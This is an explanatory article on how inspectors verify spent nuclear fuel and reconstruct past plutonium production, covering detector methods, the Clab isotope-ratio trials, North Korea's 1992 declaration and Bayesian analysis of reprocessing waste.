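For fuel in a pool, the quickest measurement uses Cherenkov light, a faint glow that the fuel's radiation produces in the water. The IAEA's viewing device, developed from astronomy equipment, detects this glow with a camera sensitive to ultraviolet light. *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Experience Verifying Spent Fuel* (Orton, Parise and colleagues, 2017) reports that each measurement takes a few seconds and doesn't require moving the fuel. Inspectors first used the device to confirm that an item was spent fuel, and later also to look for missing pins. A partly autonomous version, which the IAEA has now authorised, reduces the time that staff spend near the pool and hence their radiation dose. Inspectors can also record the energies of the gamma rays from an item in the pool, which would reveal that someone had removed or replaced spent fuel.

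The Fork detector tests the declaration more closely. Its two arms fit around an assembly under water, and each arm contains one chamber for gamma radiation and two for neutrons. It measures total gamma radiation without separating it by energy, so it cannot give the ratio of two isotopes. Inspectors have used it since the 1980s with little change, because it is simple, sturdy, portable and fast. *Nondestructive Assay Data Integration with the SKB-50 Assemblies* (Tobin, Fugate and colleagues, 2016) says that, of the instruments that combine several signals, it is the one international inspectorates use most.

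The neutrons come mainly from curium, a heavy element that builds up through repeated neutron captures. An error of 2 to 3 percent in the declared burnup changes the expected gamma signal by about the same percentage, but can change the expected amount of curium-244 by up to 13 percent. This makes the neutron count a sensitive indicator of burnup, but Gauld and colleagues conclude that it also makes the count hard to verify to better than about 10 percent, because the operator's records are uncertain.

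To interpret the readings, Euratom and the IAEA have developed software that uses the declaration to calculate which isotopes the fuel should contain and what the detector should register, usually in less than five seconds. It then compares the prediction with the measurement. It does not independently estimate burnup, cooling time or initial enrichment. Predicting readings from a declared history is easier than inferring the history from the readings, but a match is weaker evidence because other histories might also fit.

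Gauld and colleagues tested this approach at Clab in 2014 and 2015. For 15 assemblies from pressurised-water reactors, the predictions differed from the measurements by about 2.6 percent for gamma radiation and 4.6 percent for neutrons. For 15 from boiling-water reactors, the figures were 5.2 and 5.7 percent. The team had two advantages that an inspector might lack. First, SKB had supplied detailed operating histories, and the team left out ten more boiling-water assemblies whose histories were not yet available. Second, the team could use the Clab data to correct for the gamma chamber, which did not respond in proportion to the radiation. Before the correction, some predictions were 18 percent too high and others 27 percent too low. The team fitted a new correction curve to the Clab data because an earlier calibration had given a different one. They regard the chamber's uneven response as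 a possible obstacle to wider use of the Fork for exact measurements.

Gamma tomography, a newer technique, examines an assembly in more detail by using its own radiation to make a cross-sectional image, and can detect individual missing pins. *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) reports that the IAEA approved the technique in 2017 and that Finland will combine it with a neutron measurement before disposing of fuel. In mid-2025, the IAEA was still finishing a version that can run unattended.

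Finland will need these instruments soon. Its government licensed the world's first repository for spent fuel in October 2026, as World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports. Disposal cannot begin until the nuclear regulator approves the commissioning tests, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026).

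Sweden is further behind, and the IAEA expects it to start building its encapsulation plant in 2028. Tobin and colleagues thought it highly likely that the plant would measure total neutrons and the gamma rays of individual isotopes, from all sides of each assembly. Researchers have tried the isotope measurements at Clab.

### The Clab trial

*Nondestructive determination of burnup and cooling times of irradiated fuel assemblies* (1979), a paper from Los Alamos, compared the declared burnup of assemblies from materials-testing and power reactors with two ratios, cesium-134 to cesium-137 and europium-154 to cesium-137. It found that the ratios correlated with burnup, and that isotope ratios could also be used to check whether the relative cooling times of different assemblies were consistent.

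In August 2013, Favalli and colleagues used the same two ratios on 25 assemblies from pressurised-water reactors. Declared burnup ranged from 19.6 to 52.6 GWd/tU, cooling time from 4.2 to 29.2 years and initial enrichment from 2.1 to 4.1 percent. A germanium detector faced one corner of the assembly and received gamma rays through a narrow slit from a section of fuel about 15 millimetres high. A standard measurement took ten minutes.

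Sixteen of the assemblies had a normal history, which the team defined as four years or more in the reactor with only the usual month or so out for refuelling each year. Two others had an outage of about half a year. The team used these 18 assemblies to fit the model functions. With the published coefficients, the three main functions are

*C*(Cs-137) = 89.4 · *BU*^0.921 · e^(−*λ*₁₃₇*T*c),

Eu-154/Cs-137 = (0.000169 · *BU* + 0.0121) · e^(−(*λ*₁₅₄ − *λ*₁₃₇)*T*c),

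Cs-134/Cs-137 = (0.00263 · *BU* − 0.0098) · e^(−(*λ*₁₃₄ − *λ*₁₃₇)*T*c),

where *C* is the count rate, *BU* the burnup in GWd/tU, *T*c the cooling time in years and each *λ* a decay constant. The first part of each function gives the value at discharge, and the exponential accounts for decay since then. The exponent 0.921 is close to 1, as expected for cesium-137. The coefficient 89.4 applies only to that detector in that position.

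Two further functions, for ruthenium-106 and cerium-144, are based on just eight spectra of fuel that had cooled for less than eight years. All of that fuel had a burnup above 44 GWd/tU, and the functions cannot be extrapolated far outside this range. The cerium function gives a negative amount below about 28 GWd/tU.

None of the five functions contains the initial enrichment. Favalli and colleagues calculated it from the burnup with another formula,

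*IE* = 0.31 · *BU*^0.65,

which they had fitted to the operator's data. The link exists because enrichment costs money, so an operator who has paid for more of it normally keeps the fuel in the reactor until it has delivered the corresponding energy. But this is a regularity in how companies run reactors, and it has exceptions. For the assembly labelled PWR15, the 2013 estimates of burnup and cooling time were within 1 percent of the declaration, while the estimate of enrichment was 24 percent too high. The operator had used this fuel unusually heavily. Tobin and colleagues note that it reached 40.5 GWd/tU, although about 33 would have been typical for its enrichment.

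For burnup and cooling time, Favalli and colleagues looked for the pair of values that best fitted all the usable isotopes. The average deviations from the declared values were as follows:

| Measurements | Burnup | Cooling time | Initial enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: 25 spectra, cesium-137 and europium-154 | 4.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 2013: 15 spectra of fuel cooled under 20 years, cesium-134 added | 5.2% | 4.6% | 3.6% |
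| 2013: 8 spectra of fuel cooled under 8 years, all five isotopes | 4.0% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 2014: 19 assemblies measured again | 5.4% | 3.3% | 6.8% |

Some individual errors were much larger. Using only cesium-137 and europium-154 gave a cooling time that was 20.8 percent too short for PWR7 and 20.2 percent too long for PWR1. Adding cesium-134 reduced these errors to 1.7 and 3.5 percent.

The team used the declared burnup and cooling times of these same assemblies to determine the coefficients, so the 2013 percentages measure how far the assemblies scatter around the fitted curves, not how accurate the method would be for an inspector measuring fuel of unknown history. A proper test of that accuracy would apply the finished curves to other fuel.

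The second campaign, in October 2014, was a partly independent test of the original fit. The team measured the same 25 assemblies with a different detector, near the top of the fuel instead of the bottom, and from all four corners. They kept every coefficient except the first, which they rescaled because the new equipment registered only about 58 percent as many counts. About 70 percent of the burnup and cooling-time results were within 3 percent of the declared values. The reported average difference for burnup is 5.4 percent, but the listed results average 3.5 percent. All the assemblies in this comparison had contributed to the original fit except PWR22, which had spent only three years in the reactor. Its burnup result was within 0.2 percent of the declared value and its cooling time within 0.6 percent, which is excellent agreement, but for only one assembly.

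### Two histories with the same cesium ratio

The coefficients make it possible to see how much each isotope contributes. Take fuel with a burnup of 40 GWd/tU that has cooled for ten years. The difference between the two cesium decay constants is about 0.313 per year, so the predicted ratio of cesium-134 to cesium-137 is

(0.00263 · 40 − 0.0098) · e^(−0.313 · 10) ≈ 0.0954 · 0.0435 ≈ 0.00415.

At a burnup of 50 GWd/tU, the first factor is 0.1217, about 28 percent higher. But the ratio falls by roughly 27 percent a year, so a little over nine months of extra cooling cancels the difference. Fuel at 50 GWd/tU that has cooled for about 10.8 years therefore has the same cesium ratio. The other two quantities differ:

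| Quantity | 40 GWd/tU, 10 years | 50 GWd/tU, 10.8 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium-134 / cesium-137 | 0.00415 | 0.00415 | none |
| Europium-154 / cesium-137 | 0.0106 | 0.0110 | about 4% |
| Cesium-137 counts per second | 2,120 | 2,560 | about 21% |

Whether an inspector could rely on the 4 percent difference in the europium ratio depends on the detector. On one assembly that had cooled for five years, Favalli and colleagues measured the ratio to about 0.5 percent with the germanium detector, but only to 4.2 percent with a lanthanum bromide detector. The lanthanum bromide detector needs no cooling system and handles much higher count rates, but it separates gamma-ray energies less well.

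These figures are for a single measurement, and a repeat can differ by more. Solans, Sjöstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Spent Nuclear Fuel passive gamma analysis and reproducibility*, compared two measurement campaigns on the SKB-50, a set of 50 assemblies at Clab that includes the 25 in the trial. The cesium-137 count rate was reproducible to between 2 and 4 percent. The ratios of europium-154 and cesium-134 to cesium-137 were reproducible to between 0.4 and 5 percent with a self-calibration method that requires no detailed knowledge of the equipment. A 4 percent difference in the europium ratio could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between campaigns, but a 21 percent difference in the count rate is much larger than that variation.

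In this example the count rate separates the two histories best, but unlike a ratio, it depends on the measuring conditions. Even a slight bend in the assembly can affect it. An inspector can use the count rate only with equipment calibrated on other assemblies, which in practice must have trusted declarations.

### Assemblies with unusual histories

The SKB-50 consists of 25 assemblies from pressurised-water reactors and 25 from boiling-water reactors. Tobin and colleagues explain that the project chose them to span the range of fuel Sweden intends to bury, and to include more under-used and over-used assemblies than a random sample would.

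Two of them, PWR24 and PWR25, entered a reactor within a day of each other in 1980. Each had produced about 19 GWd/tU when the operator took it out. PWR24 went back in about ten years later and produced another 4 GWd/tU, while PWR25 never went back. Most of the fission products in PWR24 are therefore as old as those in PWR25, but its declared cooling time is 11 years shorter because it runs from the final discharge. Anyone who knew only the declared burnup and cooling time would expect PWR24 to contain more of the shorter-lived isotopes than it does.

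Favalli and colleagues tried to detect such cases from cesium-134. Because of its short half-life, its amount depends more on the timing of the irradiation than the amounts of cesium-137 and europium-154 do. They first estimated burnup and cooling time from all three isotopes. They then calculated the ratio of cesium-134 to cesium-137 expected from those estimates, and divided the difference between the measured and calculated ratios by the measurement uncertainty. They flagged the assembly if the result was above 8 or below -8. A negative result generally meant that the fuel had spent time outside the reactor between periods of use, and a positive one that the operator had removed it before it was fully used.

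| Flagged assembly | Result | History according to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| PWR23 | +29 | 1 year in the reactor, 1 out, 1 in |
| PWR11 | −23 | 3 years in, 2 out, 1 in |
| PWR18 | −18 | 2 years in, 1 out, 1 in, 1.5 out, 0.5 in |
| PWR17 | −11 | 2 years in, 2 out, 1 in |
| PWR7 | −11 | Normal |
| PWR24 | −9 | 4 years in, 10 out, 1 in |
| PWR22 | +9 | 3 years in |
| PWR16, one corner only | +9 | 2.5 years in, 0.5 out, 1 in |

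Seven of the 25 assemblies had clearly unusual histories, and the test identified six of them. The seventh, PWR6, had spent two years out of the reactor, but its results agreed well with the declaration. Of the two assemblies with half-year outages, PWR14 passed as normal, and PWR16 exceeded the threshold at only one of its four corners. PWR7 was a false alarm. The team suspected it had been in an unusual position in the reactor, because it had reached a lower burnup than similar fuel.

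Six out of seven is encouraging, but the team chose the threshold for these same data, so the success rate on other fuel could be lower. The threshold is also very high. If only measurement uncertainty made normal assemblies differ from the curve, a result of −11 would almost never occur, so the formulas must leave out other real differences between assemblies. The team also described the test for fuel cooled for less than about 20 years, and PWR22 had cooled for 27.

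With a complete operating history, a simulation can account for the interruptions, though not always fully. Gauld and colleagues had the dates for PWR24, but their predicted neutron count was still 13.4 percent too high, the largest error among the pressurised-water assemblies. Inspectors often have less information, and may not know when the fuel was in the reactor, how much burnup it gained in each cycle or how long it was near control rods, which absorb neutrons. They usually know the general type of assembly but not whether some pins contained neutron absorbers or had a different enrichment from the rest.

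### Age and position in the fuel

When Favalli and colleagues measured PWR12 after 26 years of cooling, almost no cesium-134 was left. They had to rely on cesium-137 and a europium ratio with 7.2 percent uncertainty, and they overestimated burnup by 11.8 percent. This is a practical problem for disposal, because Tobin and Jansson expected Swedish fuel to be about 30 years old on average by the time it is encapsulated.

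The result also depends on where the detector points. A declaration gives the average burnup of the whole assembly, but the ends of the fuel receive fewer neutrons than the middle. Along PWR9, which had a declared average of 45.8 GWd/tU, the estimates were between about 45 and 46 over most of the length but fell to 28.4 near one end. The estimated initial enrichment also fell, from 3.76 to 2.75 percent, but only because the team had calculated it from the burnup.

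The sides of an assembly can differ too. For PWR16, with a declared burnup of 40.4 GWd/tU and 17.15 years of cooling, the estimates from the four corners ranged from 37.1 to 43.3 GWd/tU and from 15.5 to 18.8 years. Their averages were 40.6 GWd/tU and 17.4 years, both within 2 percent of the declaration. Measuring all four corners is therefore worthwhile, but the Swedish plant is to fill one canister a day, and Tobin and Jansson considered it unreasonable to plan more than one measurement of about 30 minutes per assembly.

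The burnup estimates for two assemblies, PWR4 and PWR5, were within 5 percent of the declared values in 2013 but 11.0 and 14.9 percent too low in 2014. Favalli and colleagues found a clue in cobalt-60, which forms when neutrons strike the metal parts of an assembly. Decay should have reduced the ratio of cobalt-60 to cesium-137 by about 12 percent over the 14 months between the campaigns, but the measured ratio rose in both assemblies and nearly doubled in PWR5.

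The likely explanation is that the detector was now facing a spacer, one of the metal grids that hold the pins in place. A spacer blocks some of the gamma rays and alters the burnup of the fuel beside it. According to the operator's figures, the burnup of these two assemblies was also about 4 percent higher at the first measuring position than at the second. The team suggested using a camera or scanning the fuel vertically to keep the detector away from spacers. They had an earlier measurement to compare with, which an inspector seeing an assembly for the first time would not have.

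### Gases and archived samples

Laboratory analysis of small samples avoids the difficulty of measuring the interior of a whole assembly, but it has other difficulties. One test used krypton and xenon from samples spaced along a fuel pin with a well-documented history. Isotope ratios that depend on fluence rose with burnup, and a ratio that depends on flux rose with local power, as theory predicts. But some of the measurements disagreed with a detailed simulation of the pin, possibly because the simulation was too simple or its cross sections were inaccurate. Volatile fission products can also leak from the fuel, and Jaffke and colleagues cite losses of 13 percent or more for fuel from pressurised-water reactors.

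The team's own ten samples came from an archive at Los Alamos and had much sparser records than the Clab assemblies. All were listed as natural uranium, eight as metal and two as oxide. The team dissolved the material, separated the uranium from the plutonium, and measured the isotopes of both with a mass spectrometer. They measured the fission products by their gamma rays.

Two independent ratios, uranium-235 to uranium-238 and uranium-236 to uranium-235, were used to estimate the fluence. On the real samples, the two results differed by 19.9 percent on average, compared with errors of about 0.5 percent in the simulations. The average covers only the samples with a fluence above about 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, which contained enough uranium-236. Contamination with uranium-236 made the second ratio unusable for two samples.

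The cooling times disagreed even more. The team calculated each one from up to three pairs of fission products, and the pairs that included europium-155 gave times that differed by about 37 percent on average from those given by cesium-137 and antimony-125. For fuel that has cooled for 20 years, that would be a difference of more than seven years. The known weaknesses of the formulas could explain only a few percent of the difference. Jaffke and colleagues suspected that chemical processes had separated some of the elements and changed their proportions in the samples.

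Cesium-137 and antimony-125 gave cooling times close to 20 years, the average age reported for the samples. This pair also had the smallest error in the simulations, so there is good reason to prefer it. But the average age was the only outside evidence of which pair to trust, and it is a much looser standard than a discharge date for each sample.

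## Reconstructing past production from waste, reactor parts and records

Measuring one fuel assembly checks one entry in the operator's records. In 1992 the IAEA had to work out whether a whole country had declared all the plutonium it had separated, and its main evidence was a set of samples.

### North Korea's declaration

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until April 1992. It submitted an initial report on its nuclear material in May, and inspections began the same month. The report listed a building at Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory. This was a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium from the waste. North Korea declared that it had run the plant only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 100 grams of plutonium by reprocessing damaged fuel rods from a small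 reactor nearby.

According to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), the inspectors sampled the declared plutonium, several kinds of waste and material left in the equipment. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers had handled the purified plutonium. The operators were willing to provide the most radioactive waste but had no equipment for sampling it, so they improvised. North Korean officials said that some of the operators received excessive radiation doses. The IAEA's laboratory in Austria and partner laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the material.

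The swipe results contradicted the declared date and pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Plutonium-241 decays to americium-241, and freshly purified plutonium contains hardly any americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was purified.

The plutonium did not match the waste either, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Some plutonium always stays behind in the waste, and it should have the same mixture of isotopes as the plutonium separated from the same fuel. The share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the declared plutonium, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel as well. According to the report, the plutonium was also inconsistent with the declared history of the fuel. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had received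 more irradiation than North Korea claimed.

Hans Blix, the director general, explained the problem to the UN Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published. He compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves. One would be undeclared plutonium that matched the known waste, and the other undeclared waste that matched the known plutonium.

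### Grams or kilograms

Blix told the Council that the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. An isotope ratio is the same in a gram of material as in a tonne. That helps when measuring a fuel assembly, but in North Korea it meant that inspectors could tell almost nothing from the samples about how much plutonium was missing, even though the samples were strong evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

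Albright reports that IAEA inspectors worked out two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from an older research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most, or additional fuel from the newer reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. Albright used information from intelligence agencies and inspections to estimate that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

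North Korea said that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly accounted for differences in irradiation within the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the measurements from the glove boxes. North Korea provided few operating records to support its account.

Any undeclared waste would have been further evidence of how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Blix said that separating one kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images showed two sites at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. The IAEA asked to take samples there, but North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme.

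In February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, its first such request for an undeclared site. North Korea rejected the request and on 12 March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found the country in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. Talks in Pyongyang that September made no progress on the inconsistencies, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993).

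### The reactor core that inspectors could not sample

The fuel still in the reactor offered another way to settle the question. North Korea said this was the reactor's first core, in place since 1986. If so, the country could not have removed enough fuel earlier to obtain kilograms of plutonium. But the reactor had shut down for 70 to 100 days in 1989, and outsiders suspected that the operators had replaced some or all of the fuel then.

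Inspectors wanted to be present when the operators unloaded the core so they could set aside a few hundred rods from known positions to measure later. They needed to know the positions because a lightly irradiated rod might have spent eight years near the edge of the core, where the flux is lower, or a much shorter time near the middle.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading without these arrangements. It offered to let inspectors sample the rods later, in the storage pond, but the IAEA declined because nobody would be able to tell where each rod had been. In early June the agency reported that the opportunity had gone. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the situation irreversible. All the fuel still existed and inspectors were watching over it, but without a record of the rods' positions it had lost much of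 its value as evidence.

That October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its existing programme in exchange for two power reactors and other benefits. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), an excerpt from a history published by the IAEA, says the agreement postponed verification of the initial report until a significant part of the reactor project was finished. Observers took this to mean a delay of at least five to seven years. Fischer counts detecting the mismatch as a success for the IAEA's new analytical techniques, but at the end of 1995 the agency still could not verify that the report was complete.

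The freeze lasted nine years. In 2003 North Korea restarted the reactor and reprocessed the fuel it had unloaded in 1994 (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021, *Verifying North Korea’s Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*). Reconstructing the early history now requires other evidence.

### Traces in the reactor itself

Nuclear archaeology means reconstructing a facility's past production from samples and records. Researchers proposed it in the 1990s to support disarmament. *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology* (Reistad, Glaser and colleagues, 2022) puts the uncertainty in the world's stock of weapons material at the equivalent of thousands of weapons, partly because states are unsure of their own totals. In the United States, estimated acquisitions of plutonium exceeded the actual inventory by 2.4 tonnes, and it isn't clear whether those 2.4 tonnes ever existed.

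Fuel leaves a reactor after a few years, but structural parts can stay for its whole life. In some reactors these parts include graphite blocks, which slow neutrons down. The graphite contains traces of other elements. Some of these trace atoms capture neutrons and become different isotopes, so the isotope ratio of a trace element changes with fluence. Plutonium also forms by neutron capture, so the fluence in the graphite is related to the amount of plutonium that formed in the fuel beside it.

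De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt set out what makes an isotope ratio suitable. Both isotopes should be stable or very long-lived, so that the ratio depends on neutron exposure and not on elapsed time. They should belong to the same element, because a trace element's isotopes start out in their natural proportions even though the amount of the element in the fresh graphite is usually unknown. Other elements must not produce significant amounts of either isotope, and the chosen element must not be a noble gas, which could leak out.

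The precision of the result depends on how steeply the ratio changes. For small errors,

Δ*Φ*/*Φ* = (1/*S*) · Δ*R*/*R*,

where *R* is the ratio, *Φ* the fluence and *S* the sensitivity factor, which is the percentage change in the ratio for a 1 percent change in fluence. If *S* is 0.5, a 2 percent error in the ratio becomes a 4 percent error in the fluence. If *S* is 0.1, it becomes 20 percent. The factor changes as the reactor operates, so a ratio that works well for a young reactor may be of little use for an old one.

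A single sample gives the fluence at a single point. To estimate total production, researchers need samples from many places and a model of how the flux varied between them.

The main practical demonstration took place at Trawsfynydd, a nuclear power station in Wales. In the 1990s an American and British team took graphite samples from a reactor core there, measured titanium isotope ratios and deduced the total plutonium the reactor had produced. Rademacher and Göttsche (2024), in *Forensic Measurements for Nuclear Archaeology*, describe the trial and have begun to reanalyse the case with several isotope ratios at once. They hope to recover details such as the operating period and power level, which can't be worked out from fluence alone because it is a lifetime total.

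For future monitoring, researchers have proposed placing small tags of known composition inside a reactor and collecting them at later inspections. A tag could contain whichever isotopes respond best to the expected fluence. The idea is still a concept, and it requires the operator's co-operation from the start.

### Working back from waste

Reprocessing waste contains nearly all the fission products from the fuel, so it preserves much of the information described earlier for spent fuel, even after the fuel is gone. Antonio Figueroa, Benjamin Jung and Malte Göttsche, who began this work at RWTH Aachen University, have developed a way to infer burnup and cooling time from isotope ratios in the waste.

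They use Bayesian inference, a method for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The prior is what the inspectors believe before the measurement, expressed as a probability for each possible history. It might come from a declaration, satellite images or the physical limits of the reactor. The likelihood is the probability of the measured ratios if a given history were true. The posterior is what the inspectors should believe afterwards, and Bayes' rule gives it as

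posterior ∝ likelihood × prior,

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a declared history would leave an isotope ratio of 1.00 and an alternative would leave 1.10. The laboratory measures 1.08, with an uncertainty of 0.05. If the inspectors initially thought the two histories equally likely, the probability of the declared one falls from 50 to about 23 percent. If they were initially 90 percent sure of the declaration, the same measurement leaves them about 73 percent sure, so they still favor it. Two inspectors with the same data can therefore reasonably reach different conclusions if they started with different beliefs.

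In practice, burnup and cooling time can take any value within a range, so there are far more than two candidate histories. The computer explores them with a random walk that most often visits those with the highest posterior probability. Each step requires predicting the ratios, and a full reactor simulation would take too long. The group therefore runs a limited number of simulations, often fewer than 500, and fits a statistical model that interpolates between them.

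The group's first simulations show how much the prior can contribute. The simulated waste came from one batch of fuel with a burnup of 1.793 GWd/tU and a cooling time of 29.6 years. With a prior that allowed any cooling time up to 50 years, the method gave a burnup of 1.79 ± 0.09 GWd/tU and a cooling time of 29.7 ± 1.8 years. With a prior that allowed only 27 to 31 years, and a similarly narrow range of burnup, the uncertainty in cooling time fell to 1.0 year. Most of that improvement came from the narrower prior, since the range of 27 to 31 years gives an uncertainty of about 1.2 years even without any data from the waste.

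Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, ran a larger test with one batch of waste at a time. They tested whether the method could identify which of three reactor types the waste came from and estimate burnup, cooling time, initial enrichment and power density. They assumed 10 percent uncertainty in every isotope ratio and counted an estimate as successful if the true value lay within the region containing 95 percent of the posterior probability.

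In 573 of 600 simulated cases, the method identified the reactor and recovered all four quantities. It named the wrong type of reactor once and could not decide between two types once. Apart from a few outliers, the 95 percent regions were much narrower than the prior ranges, so the simulated waste did add information. The success rate is weaker evidence of this, because a correctly calculated 95 percent region should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time, even if it is too wide to be useful.

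The test data also came from the same statistical models that the method used to interpret them, so the test could not reveal errors in those models.

### Why mixed waste is harder

A reprocessing plant may put waste from many batches of fuel into the same tank. A sample then gives only the combined ratio. For two batches, the ratio of isotope *i* to isotope *j* is

*R* = (*α* · *N*ᵢ₁ + *N*ᵢ₂)/(*α* · *N*ⱼ₁ + *N*ⱼ₂),

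where *N*ᵢ₁ is the amount of isotope *i* in waste from the first batch, and so on, and *α* is the amount of material from the first batch relative to the second.

Many combinations of batches can give the same isotope ratio in mixed waste. Similarly, equal cups of 1 percent and 5 percent salt water make a 3 percent mixture, and so do equal cups of 2 percent and 4 percent. If the cups also contained sugar, in amounts related to the salt, measuring the sugar could rule out some combinations. Additional isotope ratios help in the same way, but each additional batch adds unknowns. A single batch has two unknowns, its burnup and cooling time, while a mixture of two batches has five, because the mixing ratio is also unknown.

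Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Swapping the labels of the two batches and inverting the mixing ratio describes the same physical history, so the calculation can return two solutions for one tank, such as mixing ratios of 10 and 0.1. A more serious problem is matching each burnup to its cooling time. The 2024 analysis treated each quantity separately and lost that connection, though Jung and colleagues suggest that grouping the solutions statistically could recover it.

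They tested ten combinations of burnup and cooling time at 19 mixing ratios each. The method usually succeeded when both batches had a high burnup of 40 to 45 GWd/tU. It also did well with one high and one low burnup, except in some cases where the low-burnup batch made up very little of the mixture. It mostly failed when both batches had a low burnup, of 1.5 and 3 GWd/tU. Even then, it placed 99 percent of the probability below 15 GWd/tU, so an inspector would have learned that the burnup was low.

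### A simulated check of North Korea's history

Inspectors would expect to find both low burnup and mixed waste in North Korea. Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea’s Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, imagine that the country has declared its plutonium stock and that inspectors are allowed to sample the waste. They assume that all of the waste is in one tank and that each core contributed equally to it.

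The study compares two histories. In one, the first core stayed in the reactor from 1986 to 1994, as North Korea has always said, and the four later periods of operation up to 2018 bring the total to five batches of waste. In the other, the operators replaced the whole core in 1989, which adds a sixth batch. The estimated burnups are all below 1 GWd/tU.

The ratios from the earlier study were not very sensitive at such low burnup, so the team chose eight new ones, using isotopes of barium, cadmium, europium, gadolinium and samarium. They simulated the measurements and assumed a 5 percent uncertainty in each ratio to cover errors in the measurement and the reactor model. The batches are equal in size, so the mixing ratios are known, but five batches still have ten unknowns and six have twelve. Eight ratios cannot determine that many unknowns without information from the prior.

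The team therefore ran the five-batch case with three different priors:

| Prior | Result for burnup | Result for cooling time |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic ranges from public information | A clear peak near the true value for the 1986–1994 batch and a small one for the latest batch, with little change for the others | Little change from the prior |
| Wide ranges | Clear peaks at the true values for all five batches | Little change from the prior |
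| Wrong ranges, with every burnup set too high | Probability piled up at the lower limits, towards the true values | Little change from the prior |

The simulated waste clearly contained information about burnup when the ranges were wide, but it added little when they were realistic, because public information had already narrowed the burnup about as far as the ratios could. Jung and colleagues regard the realistic result as a powerful indication that the samples are consistent with what the inspectors already believed. This is reasonable only because the runs with wide and wrong ranges showed that the measurement responds to burnup. A measurement that did not respond would also have left the prior unchanged.

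The run with wrong ranges comes closest to testing a false declaration. The true burnups lay outside the permitted ranges, so the calculation could not find them, but its estimates moved as far towards them as the ranges allowed. Inspectors who saw this pattern could ask for an explanation or repeat the analysis with wider ranges. The test covered only errors in burnup, since the declared dates were correct. The chosen ratios contained almost no information about cooling time, so the result gives no reason to expect that the method would expose a wrong date.

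To distinguish five discharges from six, the team fitted a five-batch model and a six-batch model to the same data and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each measurement from the others. This guards against preferring a model merely because it has more adjustable quantities. The model with the correct number of batches scored higher both when the simulated waste came from five batches and when it came from six. Published suspicions also include a partial replacement of the core in 1989. The study did not cover this, but the team says the model could be adapted to include it.

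Inspectors mainly want to know how much plutonium the reactor produced. With the two histories weighted equally, the prior estimate for the reactor's whole lifetime was 81 ± 3 kilograms. The estimate moved to 79 ± 2 kilograms when the simulated waste came from five batches, and to 83 ± 3 kilograms when it came from six. Both shifts were in the right direction, and the true values lay well within the final ranges. But the corrections were modest, at about 2 kilograms each, and precision improved slightly in the five-batch case and not at all in the six-batch case. The main benefit was learning which of the two histories was right.

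The starting figure also looks more certain than it is. From much the same public information, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimated 77 ± 9.9 kilograms for the history with five discharges. They got this range by assuming that the reactor ran at the low end of its estimated performance in every period after 1994, and then at the high end in every period. Jung and colleagues drew the burnup of each batch at random from its own range, so high and low values partly cancelled out. That method is appropriate if the errors in the separate periods are independent. But if analysts have misjudged the reactor's power, all the periods will be wrong in the same direction, and the wider range is safer.

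Jung and colleagues recommend comparing the waste with other evidence, such as isotope ratios in the reactor's graphite. The graphite records the fluence over the reactor's lifetime, while the waste can help distinguish one batch from another. A declaration would be considerably more credible if two such different methods both supported it.

### First tests on real measurements

All the results so far came from simulations. In *Nuclear Archaeology Based On Measurements Of Reprocessing Waste*, Figueroa and Goettsche began to apply the method to real data. They used SFCOMPO, an international database of measured spent-fuel compositions, and measurements of samples of highly radioactive liquid reprocessing waste from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Karlsruhe.

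Jung reported further progress at a 2026 meeting of the German Physical Society (DPG). According to the abstract in DPG's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026), the method used SFCOMPO data to correctly reconstruct the operating parameters of a pressurised-water reactor and a Magnox reactor, the same general type as North Korea's. Jung fairly describes these results as first steps towards validation, since they show that the method can work on data that did not come from its own model. But SFCOMPO contains measurements of spent fuel, not of waste from several batches mixed in one tank, and mixing caused most of the trouble in the simulations.

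### Starting from operating records

Reactor operators also leave behind many written records. In 2008, during international talks on its nuclear programme, North Korea handed over 18,000 pages of records to support its plutonium declaration. The US government had proposed a verification plan that included full access to original documents. Reistad and colleagues report that little is publicly known about what came of the effort. They set out to test how much such records can reveal.

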